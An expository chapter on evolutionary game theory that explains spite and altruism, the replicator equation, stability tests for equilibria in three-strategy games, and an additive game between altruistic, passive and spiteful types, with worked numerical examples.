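# When spiteful and cooperative strategies are stable in replicator dynamics

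## Spite, altruism and the replicator equation

In evolutionary biology, spite is behaviour that harms both the actor and another individual. In 1970 the biologist W. D. Hamilton asked whether natural selection could ever lead an animal to harm itself in order to harm another more. Six years earlier he had thought not, but according to Foster, Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2001), in *Spite*, he changed his mind after discussions with George Price. He now thought selection could favour spite when relatedness is negative, meaning that the victim is less likely than a random member of the population to carry the actor's genes. He still expected spite to matter little in nature, because that condition is hard to meet and the harm to the actor has to be close to zero.

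Altruism, which lowers the helper's own reproductive success, poses the same kind of puzzle as spite, and evolutionary game theory offers a single framework for both. A modeller treats each way of behaving as a strategy, measures payoffs in reproductive success, and tracks each strategy's share of the population as strategies with higher payoffs spread. The populations considered here contain at least three strategies: some individuals lower their own payoff to help others, some lower it to harm others, and some do neither.

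### Four kinds of social act

Biologists sort social acts by their effect on the individual who acts and on the individual at the receiving end.

| | Recipient gains | Recipient loses |
|---|---|---|
| **Actor gains** | mutual benefit | selfishness |
| **Actor loses** | altruism | spite |

The scheme is Hamilton's, but the label "mutual benefit" comes from West, Griffin and Gardner (2007), who chose it in *Social semantics* to avoid the other meanings of "cooperation" and "mutualism". Gains and losses are absolute changes in an individual's own lifetime number of offspring. An animal that loses one offspring while causing its neighbour to lose three has still lost one, even if it is now better off relative to the neighbour.

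Many apparent cases of spite turn out to be selfish when their effects are counted over the actor's lifetime. Larvae of the mosquito *Toxorhynchites* kill the larvae around them shortly before pupating but do not eat them. A pupa is helpless, and Hamilton pointed out that a surviving neighbour might eat it. Male bower birds wreck each other's bowers, which takes effort but leaves the wrecker with less successful rivals. Hamilton called both acts selfish. Foster and colleagues list thirteen more behaviours, from piracy among gulls to mimicry among garter snakes, that other authors had described as spiteful but that probably benefit the actor. They also count harm that leaves the actor's fitness unchanged as a weak form of spite. In the models below, however, the spiteful type always loses some fitness by harming others.

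In everyday speech, spite is a motive. Watson, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game*, distinguish evolutionary spite from psychological spite, in which harm is the goal and any later benefit is secondary. Punishment also inflicts harm, but to change what the target does next. They illustrate this difference with two animal experiments. Chimpanzees were most likely to cut off a partner's food after the partner had stolen from them, while capuchins cut off a partner who had more, regardless of how the partner got it.

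Behaviour and motive need not match. Raihani and Bshary (2019), in *Punishment*, argue that people often punish to match or overtake the target. If the better standing eventually brings the punisher more offspring, the act counts as selfish, whatever the punisher felt. The models mostly leave out feelings, treating a strategy as a fixed rule for acting and defining spite by its costs to both parties. An altruist (A) incurs a cost c to give its partner a benefit b. A spiteful type (S) incurs a cost k to inflict a harm h. A passive type (N) incurs no cost and has no effect on its partner. An altruist that meets a spiteful type therefore receives a payoff of −c − h.

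### The replicator equation

Two strategies are enough to show how the arithmetic works. The online textbook chapter *Replicator Dynamics* uses a small Hawk-Dove game, in which animals meet over food and either share it (Doves) or fight for it (Hawks). A payoff matrix lists what each strategy earns against each possible partner, with the individual's own strategy in the row and the partner's in the column:

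| | meets a Dove | meets a Hawk |
|---|---|---|
| **Dove** | 2 | 1 |
| **Hawk** | 3 | 0 |

The population state x is the list of shares x₁, x₂ and so on, which add up to 1. If individuals meet at random, the expected payoff of strategy i is its row of the matrix M, weighted by the shares of the partners it may meet:

fᵢ = Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ xⱼ

The population's average payoff is φ = Σᵢ xᵢ fᵢ, and the replicator equation is

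dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (fᵢ − φ).

Taylor and Jonker (1978), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, introduced the replicator equation to game theory. Schuster and Sigmund later named it, and Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, note that population geneticists and chemists had already encountered it. To derive the equation, suppose the number of individuals using strategy i grows at the rate fᵢ. The whole population then grows at the average rate φ. Strategy i's share is its number divided by the total population, and the growth rate of a quotient is the numerator's growth rate minus the denominator's, so the share grows at the rate fᵢ − φ.

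If 60 per cent of the animals are Doves, a Dove's expected payoff is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6, a Hawk's is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.8, and the average is 0.6 × 1.6 + 0.4 × 1.8 = 1.68. The Doves' payoff is 0.08 below average, so their share changes at the rate 0.6 × (1.6 − 1.68) = −0.048. After 0.1 units of time, it has fallen from 0.600 to about 0.595. If the Doves start at 40 per cent, the same calculation gives a rise to about 0.405 over the same time. From either starting point, the population approaches an even split, where both strategies have an expected payoff of 1.5 and their shares do not change.

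The replicator equation depends only on how each strategy's payoff differs from the average. Hofbauer and Sigmund point out that adding the same number to every entry in a column of the payoff matrix therefore leaves the dynamics unchanged. So although a spiteful act always lowers the actor's own payoff, the actor's share can still grow if the act lowers the average by more, which depends on who bears the harm.

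The replicator equation can also describe people who learn from each other, not only animals that breed. If individuals occasionally compare payoffs with a random other and, when the other's is higher, copy that individual's strategy with a probability proportional to the difference, the shares of the strategies follow the same equation up to a change of speed.

### Three strategies in a triangle

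With three strategies the shares still add up to 1, so any two determine the third and the population's state can be drawn in two dimensions, usually as a point in an equilateral triangle. Each corner stands for a population with only one strategy (all A, all S or all N). A point on an edge is a mixture of the two strategies at its ends, and a point in the interior has all three present. The farther a point is from an edge, the larger the share of the strategy at the opposite corner. At the centre, each strategy has a share of one third.

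As the shares change, the point traces a path through the triangle. The right-hand side of the equation has xᵢ as a factor, so a strategy with a share of zero stays at zero. A path that starts on an edge therefore stays on it, and one that starts in the interior can approach an edge but cannot reach it in finite time.

A rest point is a state at which no strategy's share changes, which happens when all the strategies present earn the same payoff. Every corner is a rest point because a lone strategy always earns the average, and the corners are called pure equilibria. A boundary equilibrium has some but not all strategies present, which in the triangle means a point along an edge. An interior equilibrium has all strategies present, and there is at most one except for special payoff values.

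For three strategies, Zeeman and Bomze classified every possible phase portrait of the replicator equation, and there are 33 if borderline payoffs are excluded. Hofbauer and Sigmund consider a full classification out of reach for four strategies, where simulations show chaos.

### What it means for an equilibrium to be stable

A rest point is of little interest if the slightest disturbance moves the population away for good. Game theorists use two families of concepts to identify the rest points that withstand small disturbances. One is based only on comparing payoffs at or near the rest point, and the other on how the population changes over time.

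The Nash equilibrium is the weakest of the payoff concepts. A group of newcomers with mix y gets an average payoff of y·Mx when its members meet a population in state x. The state x is a Nash equilibrium if y·Mx ≤ x·Mx for every y, so that no group of newcomers does better against the residents than the residents do. It is strict if every group with a different mix does worse.

Maynard Smith and Price (1973) added a test against small invasions, originally to explain why animals so often settle conflicts without serious injury. A state x is an evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS, if for every other y one of these holds:

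- x·Mx > y·Mx, or
- x·Mx = y·Mx and x·My > y·My.

In words, newcomers either do worse against residents than residents do against each other, or do equally well against residents but worse against other newcomers than residents do. Sandholm (2007), in *Evolutionary Game Theory*, also defines a weaker condition, the neutrally stable strategy, which allows a tie in the last comparison too. Newcomers cannot gain on the residents of such a population, but they may persist.

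Dynamic stability concepts describe what happens after a small push. A rest point is Lyapunov stable if populations that start close to it stay close, and asymptotically stable if they also return to it. The starting populations that end at a given equilibrium form its basin of attraction. Basins matter because a strategy's stability does not show whether a population will ever get near it. In a hunting game from Sandholm, a hare hunter always earns h, while a stag hunter earns s if the partner also hunts stag and nothing otherwise. With h = 1 and s = 4, stag hunters earn more once they exceed a quarter of the population. The all-hare and all-stag populations are both asymptotically stable, and their basins meet at 25 per cent stag hunters.

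For games between pairs the concepts line up as follows, with each arrow meaning "implies":

strict Nash → ESS → asymptotically stable → Lyapunov stable → Nash → rest point

An ESS is neutrally stable, and Bomze and Weibull (1995) show in *Does Neutral Stability Imply Lyapunov Stability?* that neutral stability implies Lyapunov stability for pairwise interactions. They also construct an example outside that setting in which even an ESS is not Lyapunov stable, so the implication needs to be checked separately when more than two individuals interact at once.

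None of these implications holds in reverse in general, and rock, paper, scissors gives several counterexamples. Let the payoff be w for a win, −l for a loss and 0 for a tie. An equal mix of the three strategies is a Nash equilibrium for any w and l. If w is greater than l, the mix is an ESS, and every population with all three strategies present spirals in to it. If w equals l, the mix is only neutrally stable, and the population circles it forever on a closed orbit set by its starting point. If w is less than l, the mix is still a Nash equilibrium, but no population that starts elsewhere reaches it. The population instead spirals outward toward a heteroclinic cycle, a loop from corner to corner in which it spends longer and longer near each corner before moving on.

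ESS and asymptotic stability coincide when there are two strategies, apart from borderline payoffs, but can differ when there are three. Taylor and Jonker showed this with a payoff matrix whose rows are (2, 1, 5), (5, 1, 0) and (1, 4, 3). Its interior equilibrium, with shares 15/35, 11/35 and 9/35, is asymptotically stable but not an ESS. Suppose newcomers, split 18 to 17 between the first two strategies, make up a small fraction ε of the population. The residents' average payoff falls about 0.22ε below the equilibrium payoff, while the newcomers' is only about 0.19ε below it. The newcomers therefore do better than the residents, which an ESS would not allow.

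Yet the population returns to the equilibrium. The newcomers are a mixture of two types, and the second earns far more than the first, so the population moves towards more of the second type rather than towards the newcomers' mix. It swings around the equilibrium and comes back closer than before. The newcomers could exploit their lead only by passing some gains from one type to the other to keep the 18 to 17 split. Taylor and Jonker concluded that asymptotic stability is the right concept where types do not share gains in this way, and that people would go on using the ESS anyway because it is easy to check. They were right about both, but they wrongly thought that raising the middle entry of the example's matrix slightly above 3 would produce an isolated loop to which nearby populations converge. Hofbauer and Sigmund cite a later proof that the replicator equation has no such loops when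 there are three strategies.

### The assumptions behind the equation

The replicator equation holds for an infinitely large population, or for averages over many populations. It excludes chance fluctuations, so a rare type with a good payoff never dies out through bad luck. It assumes that individuals meet at random, so an altruist is no more likely than anyone else to be paired with an altruist. It also assumes that time is continuous. Taylor and Jonker show that with separate generations a population can overshoot, and then even an ESS may not be stable.

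Offspring also copy their parent's strategy without error. Dropping this takes one extra ingredient, the probability Qⱼᵢ that a parent of type j has an offspring of type i:

dxᵢ/dt = Σⱼ xⱼ fⱼ Qⱼᵢ − xᵢ φ

If offspring always have their parent's type, this model reduces to the replicator equation. Suppose instead that one in ten of the Hawks' offspring in the earlier game is a Dove. At 60 per cent Doves, the Dove share was falling at a rate of 0.048 but now rises at 0.024, and the stable mixture moves from 50 to 65 per cent Doves. Mutation can also introduce strategies that were absent, so a corner may no longer be a rest point. Payoffs in this model act as birth rates and cannot be negative, so a model that includes harm must give everyone a baseline payoff. The size of that baseline affects the result, unlike in the replicator equation, because a higher birth rate produces more mutants.

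After the plain case, the sections that follow relax these assumptions one at a time.

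## Finding the equilibria of a three-strategy game and testing their stability

Apart from borderline cases, a three-strategy game has at most seven rest points: the three corners, one mixture on each edge and one point in the interior. Simple arithmetic on the payoff matrix is enough to find them all and test their stability. Let aᵢⱼ be the payoff to strategy i when it meets strategy j.

### From payoffs to gains

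Adding a constant d to column j leaves the dynamics unchanged, because every strategy's payoff and the average all rise by d·xⱼ. Three of the nine payoffs can therefore be set to zero. Subtracting aⱼⱼ from each column j turns the matrix into a table of the numbers

gᵢⱼ = aᵢⱼ − aⱼⱼ.

Each gᵢⱼ is what a rare i earns in a population of j minus what the residents earn from each other. A rare i gains on j if gᵢⱼ is positive and loses if it is negative. Zeeman (1980), in *Population Dynamics from Game Theory*, proves that two matrices produce exactly the same motion only if they differ by constants added to columns, so no other simplification of this kind exists.

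One of Zeeman's examples has rest points of nearly every kind. Its table of gains is

| | meets 1 | meets 2 | meets 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Strategy 1** | 0 | 6 | −4 |
| **Strategy 2** | −3 | 0 | 5 |
| **Strategy 3** | −1 | 3 | 0 |

### Corners

Near corner j almost everyone plays j, so a rare strategy i earns about aᵢⱼ while the average is about aⱼⱼ. Its share grows at the rate gᵢⱼ. The corner is asymptotically stable if aᵢⱼ is below aⱼⱼ for every other strategy i, which means both other entries in column j of the table are negative.

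In Zeeman's example, column 1 passes the test, so a population of strategy 1 resists both newcomers. Both entries in column 2 are positive, so either newcomer can invade a population of strategy 2. Column 3 has one negative and one positive entry, so in a population of strategy 3, strategy 1 dies out and strategy 2 spreads. This corner is therefore a saddle, a rest point that attracts from some directions and repels in others. If either entry in a column is zero, the test is inconclusive, because the outcome then depends on how the newcomers do against each other.

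### Edges

On the edge between strategies i and j, let x be the share of i. The difference between their payoffs is

fᵢ − fⱼ = (1 − x)gᵢⱼ − x gⱼᵢ,

and it is zero when

x = gᵢⱼ / (gᵢⱼ + gⱼᵢ) = (aᵢⱼ − aⱼⱼ) / (aᵢⱼ − aⱼⱼ + aⱼᵢ − aᵢᵢ).

This share lies between 0 and 1 only if the two gains have the same sign. If both are positive, each strategy does better when it is rare, and the population returns to the mixture after a disturbance along the edge. If both are negative, each does better when it is common, and a disturbance along the edge moves the population away from the mixture to one corner or the other. If the signs differ, there is no mixture, and the strategy with the positive gain takes over.

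*Evolutionary Game Dynamics, Cooperation, and Costly Punishment* (Armao, 2009) finds a threshold of this kind in a game between cooperators who punish defectors and defectors who do not punish. Suppose cooperation costs 1 and gives the partner 3, while punishment costs 1 and takes 4 from its target. Among cooperators, a cooperator earns 2 and a defector earns −1. Among defectors, a cooperator earns −2 and a defector earns 0. A rare cooperator therefore earns 2 less than the defectors around it, and a rare defector earns 3 less than the cooperators around it, so the payoffs are equal when cooperators make up 40 per cent of the population. This mixture is a Nash equilibrium, but it is unstable because cooperators take over when their share is above 40 per cent and disappear when it is below.

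The third strategy, k, is absent from the edge, and whether it can enter is a separate matter. With the diagonal set to zero, both residents of the mixture earn

v = gᵢⱼgⱼᵢ / (gᵢⱼ + gⱼᵢ),

and a rare k earns x gₖᵢ + (1 − x)gₖⱼ. If k earns more than v, it spreads. An edge equilibrium is therefore asymptotically stable if both residents gain on each other when rare and k earns less than they do.

| Edge | Gains when rare | Mixture | Residents earn | Absent strategy earns |
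|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 6 and −3 | none | – | – |
| 1 and 3 | −4 and −1 | 4/5 and 1/5 | −0.8 | −1.4 |
| 2 and 3 | 5 and 3 | 5/8 and 3/8 | 1.875 | 2.25 |

Both two-strategy mixtures in Zeeman's example are saddles. Strategy 2 cannot invade the mixture of 1 and 3, but without strategy 2, any small shift in the proportions of 1 and 3 moves the population further toward all 1 or all 3. Strategies 2 and 3 would coexist stably without strategy 1, but strategy 1 can invade their mixture.

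According to Hofbauer and Sigmund, a rest point is a Nash equilibrium exactly when it passes the entry test, meaning that no absent strategy would earn more there than the residents. They add that a population that starts with every strategy present can settle only at a Nash equilibrium. Such a population therefore cannot settle at a mixture where an absent strategy would earn more than the residents, even if the mixture is stable along its edge.

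### The interior

At an interior equilibrium all three strategies earn the same. Solving f₁ = f₂ = f₃ gives each strategy a weight,

wᵢ = gᵢⱼgⱼₖ + gᵢₖgₖⱼ − gⱼₖgₖⱼ,

where j and k are the other two strategies. If the three weights have the same sign, the equilibrium exists, and the share of strategy i is wᵢ divided by the sum W of all three. In Zeeman's example, w₁ = 6 × 5 + (−4) × 3 − 5 × 3 = 3. The other two weights are also 3, so each strategy has a share of one third.

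If j and k coexist stably on their edge, the weight wᵢ is positive exactly when i can enter their mixture. If the weights include both signs, there is no interior equilibrium, and every population approaches the boundary of the triangle. This always happens when one strategy is strictly dominated, meaning that another strategy, or a fixed mix of the others, earns more in every population. The dominated strategy then dies out whenever all three are present at the start.

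To test an interior equilibrium, replace x₃ by 1 − x₁ − x₂ in the equations for x₁ and x₂, and work out how their rates of change respond to a small change in each share. The four responses form a two-by-two table, the Jacobian. At the equilibrium in Zeeman's example it is

| | small rise in x₁ | small rise in x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| **Effect on the rate of x₁** | 17/9 | 22/9 |
| **Effect on the rate of x₂** | −19/9 | −23/9 |

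The trace is the sum of the entries on the main diagonal, here 17/9 − 23/9 = −2/3. The determinant is the product of those entries minus the product of the other two, here 1/3. Small disturbances die out if the trace is negative and the determinant is positive, as they are here. If the determinant is negative, the equilibrium is a saddle. If both numbers are positive, the population moves away from the equilibrium in every direction. The population spirals when the square of the trace is less than four times the determinant, as it is here (4/9 against 4/3).

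There is no need to differentiate each time. Once the diagonal is zero, let

Δ = g₁₂g₂₃g₃₁ + g₁₃g₃₂g₂₁,

which is the determinant of the table of gains. At the interior equilibrium,

trace = −Δ/W and determinant = x₁x₂x₃W.

An interior equilibrium is therefore asymptotically stable if all three weights are positive and Δ is positive. If all three weights are negative, it is a saddle. Zeeman's example has Δ = −30 + 36 = 6 and W = 9, which gives the same trace and determinant as before.

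That game has two stable outcomes, in which the population contains either all three strategies in equal shares or strategy 1 alone. The boundary between their basins of attraction is the path that leaves corner 2 and ends at the threshold mixture of 1 and 3. Zeeman notes that the same equations describe chemicals that affect each other's formation. The order in which someone adds the chemicals determines whether all three persist or only one does.

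Hofbauer and Sigmund note that the number of Nash equilibria is odd unless the payoffs are borderline, so counting them helps check the arithmetic. This game has three: corner 1, the mixture of 1 and 3, and the interior point.

### The ESS test and what it misses

For an interior equilibrium, the ESS condition becomes a test on the table of gains. Let ξᵢ be the newcomers' share of strategy i minus the residents' share, so that the three differences add up to zero. The condition is

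Σᵢⱼ ξᵢgᵢⱼξⱼ < 0

for every such ξ other than zero. Mathematicians call this negative definiteness. With three strategies it comes down to the sums sᵢⱼ = gᵢⱼ + gⱼᵢ. Both s₁₃ and s₂₃ have to be positive, and (s₁₂ − s₁₃ − s₂₃)² has to be less than 4s₁₃s₂₃.

Every ESS is asymptotically stable, so passing the test is enough to establish stability. For an equilibrium on the boundary, Taylor and Jonker apply the test only to the strategies present and require every absent strategy to earn strictly less. On an edge, this amounts to the two tests given above. Bomze (1995), in *Lotka-Volterra equation and replicator dynamics*, confirms that an edge equilibrium is an ESS exactly when it is asymptotically stable, unless the payoffs are borderline. With three strategies, an equilibrium that is stable but not an ESS therefore normally lies in the interior.

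The reason for the gap becomes clear from a proof in Hofbauer (1979), in *A Note on Evolutionary Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, written with Schuster and Sigmund. Let z be the equilibrium and consider the product

P = x₁^z₁ · x₂^z₂ · x₃^z₃,

which is largest when x = z. As the population changes, P grows at the rate z·Mx − x·Mx, the amount by which a group with the equilibrium mix would outearn the current population. At an ESS this amount is positive in every nearby state, so P keeps rising and the population has to return to z. But a population can also return without P rising all the way. If it spirals in along stretched ellipses, P falls on some parts of each turn and rises by more on others. Hofbauer sees nothing special in P and suggests that asymptotic stability may sometimes be the better thing to study.

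The equilibrium in Zeeman's example fails the ESS test because s₁₃ = −5. A few extra players of strategy 1 have a slight advantage at first, but the population spirals back to the equilibrium, as it does in Taylor and Jonker's example. A simpler argument also shows that this equilibrium is not an ESS. Zeeman proves that an interior ESS attracts every population with all strategies present, but in this game some of those populations end at corner 1.

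An interior equilibrium can be asymptotically stable over a wide range of payoffs without being an ESS. Taylor and Jonker's matrix from the previous section shows this when its middle entry is replaced by a variable m. The weights are then 17 − 2m, 11 and 8 + m, so the interior equilibrium exists for m between −8 and 8.5. As m rises, the equilibrium moves in a straight line from one edge of the triangle to another. It is an ESS only when m is below 0, but Δ = 9(3 − m), so it is asymptotically stable up to m = 3. Checking only for an ESS would therefore miss the stable equilibrium for every m from 0 up to 3.

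In the hypercycle, a ring in which each strategy benefits only from the next, the interior equilibrium can also be stable without being an ESS. If g₁₂, g₂₃ and g₃₁ are positive and the other gains are zero, this equilibrium is always stable. Hofbauer shows that it is an ESS only if the square roots of the three gains could be the sides of a triangle. Gains of 1, 1 and 3 meet this condition because √3 is less than 2, but gains of 1, 1 and 5 do not, because √5 is greater than 2.

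### Cyclic games

In a cyclic game each strategy beats one of the others and loses to the third, as in rock, paper, scissors. Suppose that, when rare, strategy 2 gains on 1, 3 gains on 2, and 1 gains on 3. Every corner is then a saddle and no edge has a mixture. All three weights are positive whatever the sizes of the gains and losses, so there is always an interior equilibrium. With losses counted as positive amounts,

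Δ = (product of the three gains) − (product of the three losses).

If the product of the gains is larger than the product of the losses, the equilibrium is stable, and Hofbauer and Sigmund report that it then attracts every population with all three strategies present. If the products are equal, the population circles the equilibrium on a closed orbit. If the product of the losses is larger, the population moves outward to the edge of the triangle.

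The equilibrium's stability depends on whether the product of the gains exceeds the product of the losses, not on their sums. For example, gains of 5, 1 and 1 have a larger sum than three losses of 2 (7 against 6) but a smaller product (5 against 8), so the equilibrium is unstable. The payoff matrix must have a zero diagonal before the products are compared, because gains and losses are measured against what the residents earn from each other.

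When every gain is 2 and every loss is 1, Δ = 8 − 1 = 7 and W = 21. The trace is −1/3 and the determinant is 7/9. Near the equilibrium, the population circles it about once every 7.3 units of time, and its distance from the equilibrium shrinks to about 30 per cent of its previous value with each circuit.

If every gain is 1 and every loss is 2, the equilibrium stays at one third each, but Δ is −7 and the trace is +1/3. A small disturbance more than triples with each turn around the equilibrium, so the population spirals outward towards the heteroclinic cycle.

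The same gains and losses explain why the population stays longer near each successive corner. Suppose it arrives near corner 1 with strategy 2 at a small share δ. Strategy 2 grows at rate 1, so it takes about ln(1/δ) to become common. Meanwhile strategy 3 shrinks at rate 2, so its share is about δ² by then. Strategy 3 must then displace strategy 2 at the next corner, which takes twice as long because it starts from δ² instead of δ.

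If the first invader starts at 1 per cent, the next starts at about one in ten thousand and the third at about one in a hundred million. A real population would probably lose a type by chance long before its share fell that low. In the equation no type ever disappears, but the average shares over time do not settle, because each stay lasts about as long as all the earlier ones together.

With unequal payoffs, each stay near a corner is longer or shorter than the last by a factor that depends on the corner. At each corner, ln(1/δ) is multiplied by the ratio of the loss to the gain there. Over a full loop, it is therefore multiplied by the product of the losses divided by the product of the gains. If this factor is above 1, the invaders start from ever smaller shares and the population approaches the cycle. If it is below 1, the population moves back towards the interior. This analysis near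 the edge of the triangle gives the same criterion as Δ, which comes from analysis near the centre.

### Why the list of possibilities is finite

Three-strategy games are simple partly because they have at most one isolated interior equilibrium. Payoffs are linear in the strategies' shares, so if all strategies earn the same at two interior points, they also earn the same everywhere on the line between them. Every point on that line is then an equilibrium, so none of them is isolated.

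The other feature is the absence of limit cycles, which are isolated loops that nearby populations approach or leave. In many systems, an equilibrium that loses its stability gives way to a small loop that then grows, which is called a Hopf bifurcation. Zeeman shows that with three strategies, a family of loops fills a whole region exactly when the trace is zero, and the loops vanish once the trace passes zero. This happens in Taylor and Jonker's matrix at m = 3, where the gains are 3, 1 and 2 and the losses are 1, 2 and 3, so both products equal 6. Zeeman could not complete the proof for all three-strategy games. Hofbauer and Sigmund credit that proof to Hofbauer in 1981.

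Zeeman counted 19 phase portraits, or maps of all the paths in the triangle, treating a portrait and its reversal as one and leaving out borderline payoffs. Counting reversals separately gives the 33 portraits mentioned in the previous section. In the directions Zeeman drew, five of the 19 have a stable interior equilibrium, four have an interior saddle, and ten have no interior equilibrium. Of those ten, four have one stable outcome on the boundary, five have two, and one has all three corners stable.

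Bomze's classification includes the borderline games. The 1983 list had 47 portraits, again counting a portrait and its reversal as one. In 1995 Bomze added two that he had left out by mistake, in which a line of rest points runs from a corner to the opposite edge. The corrected total is 49, of which 19 keep the same qualitative form when the payoffs change slightly.

Borderline games deserve attention because ties are common in simple models. Bomze's example adds a third type to the Hawk-Dove game. Retaliators share food with Doves and with each other, but fight back against Hawks. For a prize worth 2 and an injury costing 4, the payoffs are

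| | meets a Hawk | meets a Dove | meets a Retaliator |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| **Dove** | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Retaliator** | −1 | 1 | 1 |

Doves and Retaliators always earn 1 when there are no Hawks, so every mix of the two is a rest point. A rare Hawk entering such a mix earns 2y − (1 − y) = 3y − 1, where y is the share of Doves. This exceeds 1, allowing Hawks to invade, only when Doves make up more than two thirds of the population. An equal mix of Hawks and Doves is also stable. Both earn 0.5 there, and a Retaliator would earn 0.

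A small advantage for either Doves or Retaliators would break the tie and leave at most a few rest points on the edge. A modeller who finds a line of equilibria should therefore check whether the strategies are equally fit in nature or whether the model omits something that lowers the fitness of one of them.

### Four strategies and non-linear payoffs

With four strategies, the corner and entry tests work as before, but limit cycles become possible. Zeeman's example is a four-member hypercycle in which each strategy also has a small effect ε on the strategy opposite it. If ε is small and positive, every population with all four strategies present approaches the equal mixture. If ε is slightly negative, the equal mixture is unstable and nearby populations approach a limit cycle shaped like the seam on a tennis ball. A system of four chemicals can therefore change gradually from a steady mixture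 to a regular oscillation. With three chemicals, the steady mixture would break down and two of them would disappear.

Four strategies also allow chaos, where paths stay within a bounded region but never settle into a repeating pattern. Bomze cites a 1991 study by Schnabl and colleagues that mapped this behaviour for some four-strategy payoffs. According to Hofbauer and Sigmund, if no strategy's share can fall towards zero in the long run, the average shares over time converge to the interior equilibrium, even if the population never settles there.

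Payoffs are usually non-linear when individuals interact in groups of three or more. The payoff to strategy i is then a function fᵢ(x) instead of a weighted sum of the entries in a matrix row. A corner is still stable if every rare newcomer earns strictly less than the residents, and an absent strategy can still enter a mixture if it would earn more than the residents there. For the ESS test, Taylor and Jonker replace each matrix entry with the rate at which fᵢ changes with xⱼ at the equilibrium.

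In groups of three, the difference between two strategies' payoffs is generally quadratic in their shares, so equating payoffs can give two mixtures on an edge and more than one equilibrium in the interior. The formulas for the weights and for Δ no longer apply, and the argument against limit cycles fails even with three strategies, as public goods games with destructive agents show.

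## Unconditional helping and harming in a well-mixed population

Suppose that altruists help every partner they meet, that spiteful types harm every partner, and that each act always has the same cost and the same effect. If b = 3, c = 1, h = 2 and k = 0.5, the payoffs are

| | meets A | meets N | meets S |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | b − c = 2 | −c = −1 | −c − h = −3 |
| **N** | b = 3 | 0 | −h = −2 |
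| **S** | b − k = 2.5 | −k = −0.5 | −k − h = −2.5 |

### Only the actor's own cost counts

Anyone who meets an altruist receives b, so b appears in every entry of the first column. For the same reason, −h appears in every entry of the third. Adding a constant to a column does not affect the replicator dynamics, so both terms drop out. All that remains is −c throughout A's row, 0 throughout N's and −k throughout S's. The expected payoffs lead to the same result:

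f_A = 3x_A − 2x_S − 1

f_N = 3x_A − 2x_S

f_S = 3x_A − 2x_S − 0.5

In every population, a passive type (N) earns 1 more than an altruist and 0.5 more than a spiteful type, so N takes over from any starting point that includes it. Because individuals meet at random in an infinite population, no type receives more of the help or less of the harm than any other. Raising the harm from 2 to 200 would therefore make everyone worse off without changing the path of the shares. Whether a type helps or harms others also has no effect on its share. If c and k were equal, altruists and spiteful types would stay in their starting ratio while N displaced both.

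Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, call selection constant when each type has a fixed fitness. Payoffs in the additive game vary with the population, but the differences between them are constant, so the shares change as they would under constant selection. The number of altruists per passive individual shrinks in proportion to e^(−ct), and the number of spiteful types per passive individual in proportion to e^(−kt), where t is time. In one unit of time, the first ratio falls by 63 per cent and the second by 39 per cent.

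A spiteful type can still increase its share for a while, whenever the average cost per individual, c·x_A + k·x_S, exceeds k. With these numbers, that happens whenever altruists outnumber passive types. In a population that starts with 90 per cent A, 5 per cent N and 5 per cent S, the spiteful share rises to about 10.5 per cent after 2.9 units of time, then declines towards zero. N gains on S throughout, although the early phase alone might suggest that selection favours spite. *How to study the evolution of parametrized games?* (2024) quotes Morgan and Steiglitz's remark that the standard replicator dynamic "rules out" spite, which is correct for the additive game.

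The same reasoning applies to any number of strategies. *Evaluating the structure-coefficient theorem of evolutionary game theory* (2020) defines a game as additive if every payoff is the sum of one number that depends on the individual's own strategy and another that depends on the partner's. *Characterisation of reactive Nash equilibria in repeated additive games* (2026) has an example with three levels of helping: cooperation; "moderation", which helps the partner less but also reduces the actor's payoff less; and defection, which doesn't reduce the actor's payoff. Under the replicator equation with random meeting, defection wins that game for the same reason that N wins here. The spiteful type extends the scale below zero, but harming also reduces the actor's payoff, so the actor gains nothing by moving below zero.

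*Introspection Dynamics with Mutation in Additive Games* (2026) describes an equivalent test called "equal gains from switching", which a game passes if a player who changes strategy gains or loses the same amount whatever the partner does. The stag hunt fails because switching from hare to stag gains 3 if the partner hunts stag but loses 1 if the partner hunts hare.

### Altruists against spiteful types

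Without N, a spiteful type earns c − k = 0.5 more than an altruist in every mixture, so S displaces A. The average payoff is 2 − 4.5x_S, which falls from 2 when everyone is an altruist to −2.5 when everyone is spiteful. Each individual that switches from A to S gains 0.5 and reduces its partners' total payoff by 5, the 3 they no longer receive plus the 2 they now lose. If k were greater than c, A would displace S instead. In both cases, b and h don't affect which type wins.

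Requejo-Martínez (2013), in *Evolutionary game theory and the tower of Babel of cooperation*, shows that additive payoffs allow only two kinds of game between a pair of strategies, apart from ties. In a prisoner's dilemma, the strategy that is worse for the partner always gets the higher payoff, although everyone would do better if all chose the other one. In a harmony game, the strategy that is better for the partner also gets the higher payoff. Altruists face a prisoner's dilemma against both N and S, while N and S play a harmony game. An all-spiteful population is therefore stable only until the passive type, N, appears. A rare N gets −2, against −2.5 for the residents, and as N spreads the average payoff rises back to 0.

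Requejo-Martínez also studies a three-strategy game with altruists and passive types, but his third type is a parasite, which gives up 1 to take 2 from its partner. The parasite gains 1 from each act, so it is selfish in Hamilton's scheme. The type whose act has the best effect on itself still wins, but unlike in the A, N, S game, that is now the harmful type, because its act benefits it. A population that starts with all three types therefore ends up with only parasites. Each then has a payoff of −1, because the 2 it takes from others only replaces the 2 they take from it.

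Mutation maintains a small share of types that selection would otherwise eliminate. Suppose everyone in the A, N, S game has a baseline payoff of 4, and that among the offspring of passive (N) parents, one in a thousand is an altruist and one in a thousand is spiteful. Passive parents then produce new spiteful individuals at a rate of 0.004, while selection removes spiteful individuals at a rate of 0.5 times their share. These rates balance when about 0.8 per cent of the population is spiteful. Altruists lose twice as much payoff by acting, so their share settles at about 0.4 per cent.

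Requejo-Martínez found that mutation also kept altruists and passive types alive among parasites, at higher shares than he expected from the mutation rate. He concluded that the two types help each other survive. However, a type with a moderate disadvantage normally persists at a share above the rate at which mutation produces it. In one of his settings, a passive type surrounded by parasites has half as many offspring as they do. When mutation is rare, this is enough to keep the share of passive types at about twice the rate at which parasites mutate into them, with or without altruists.

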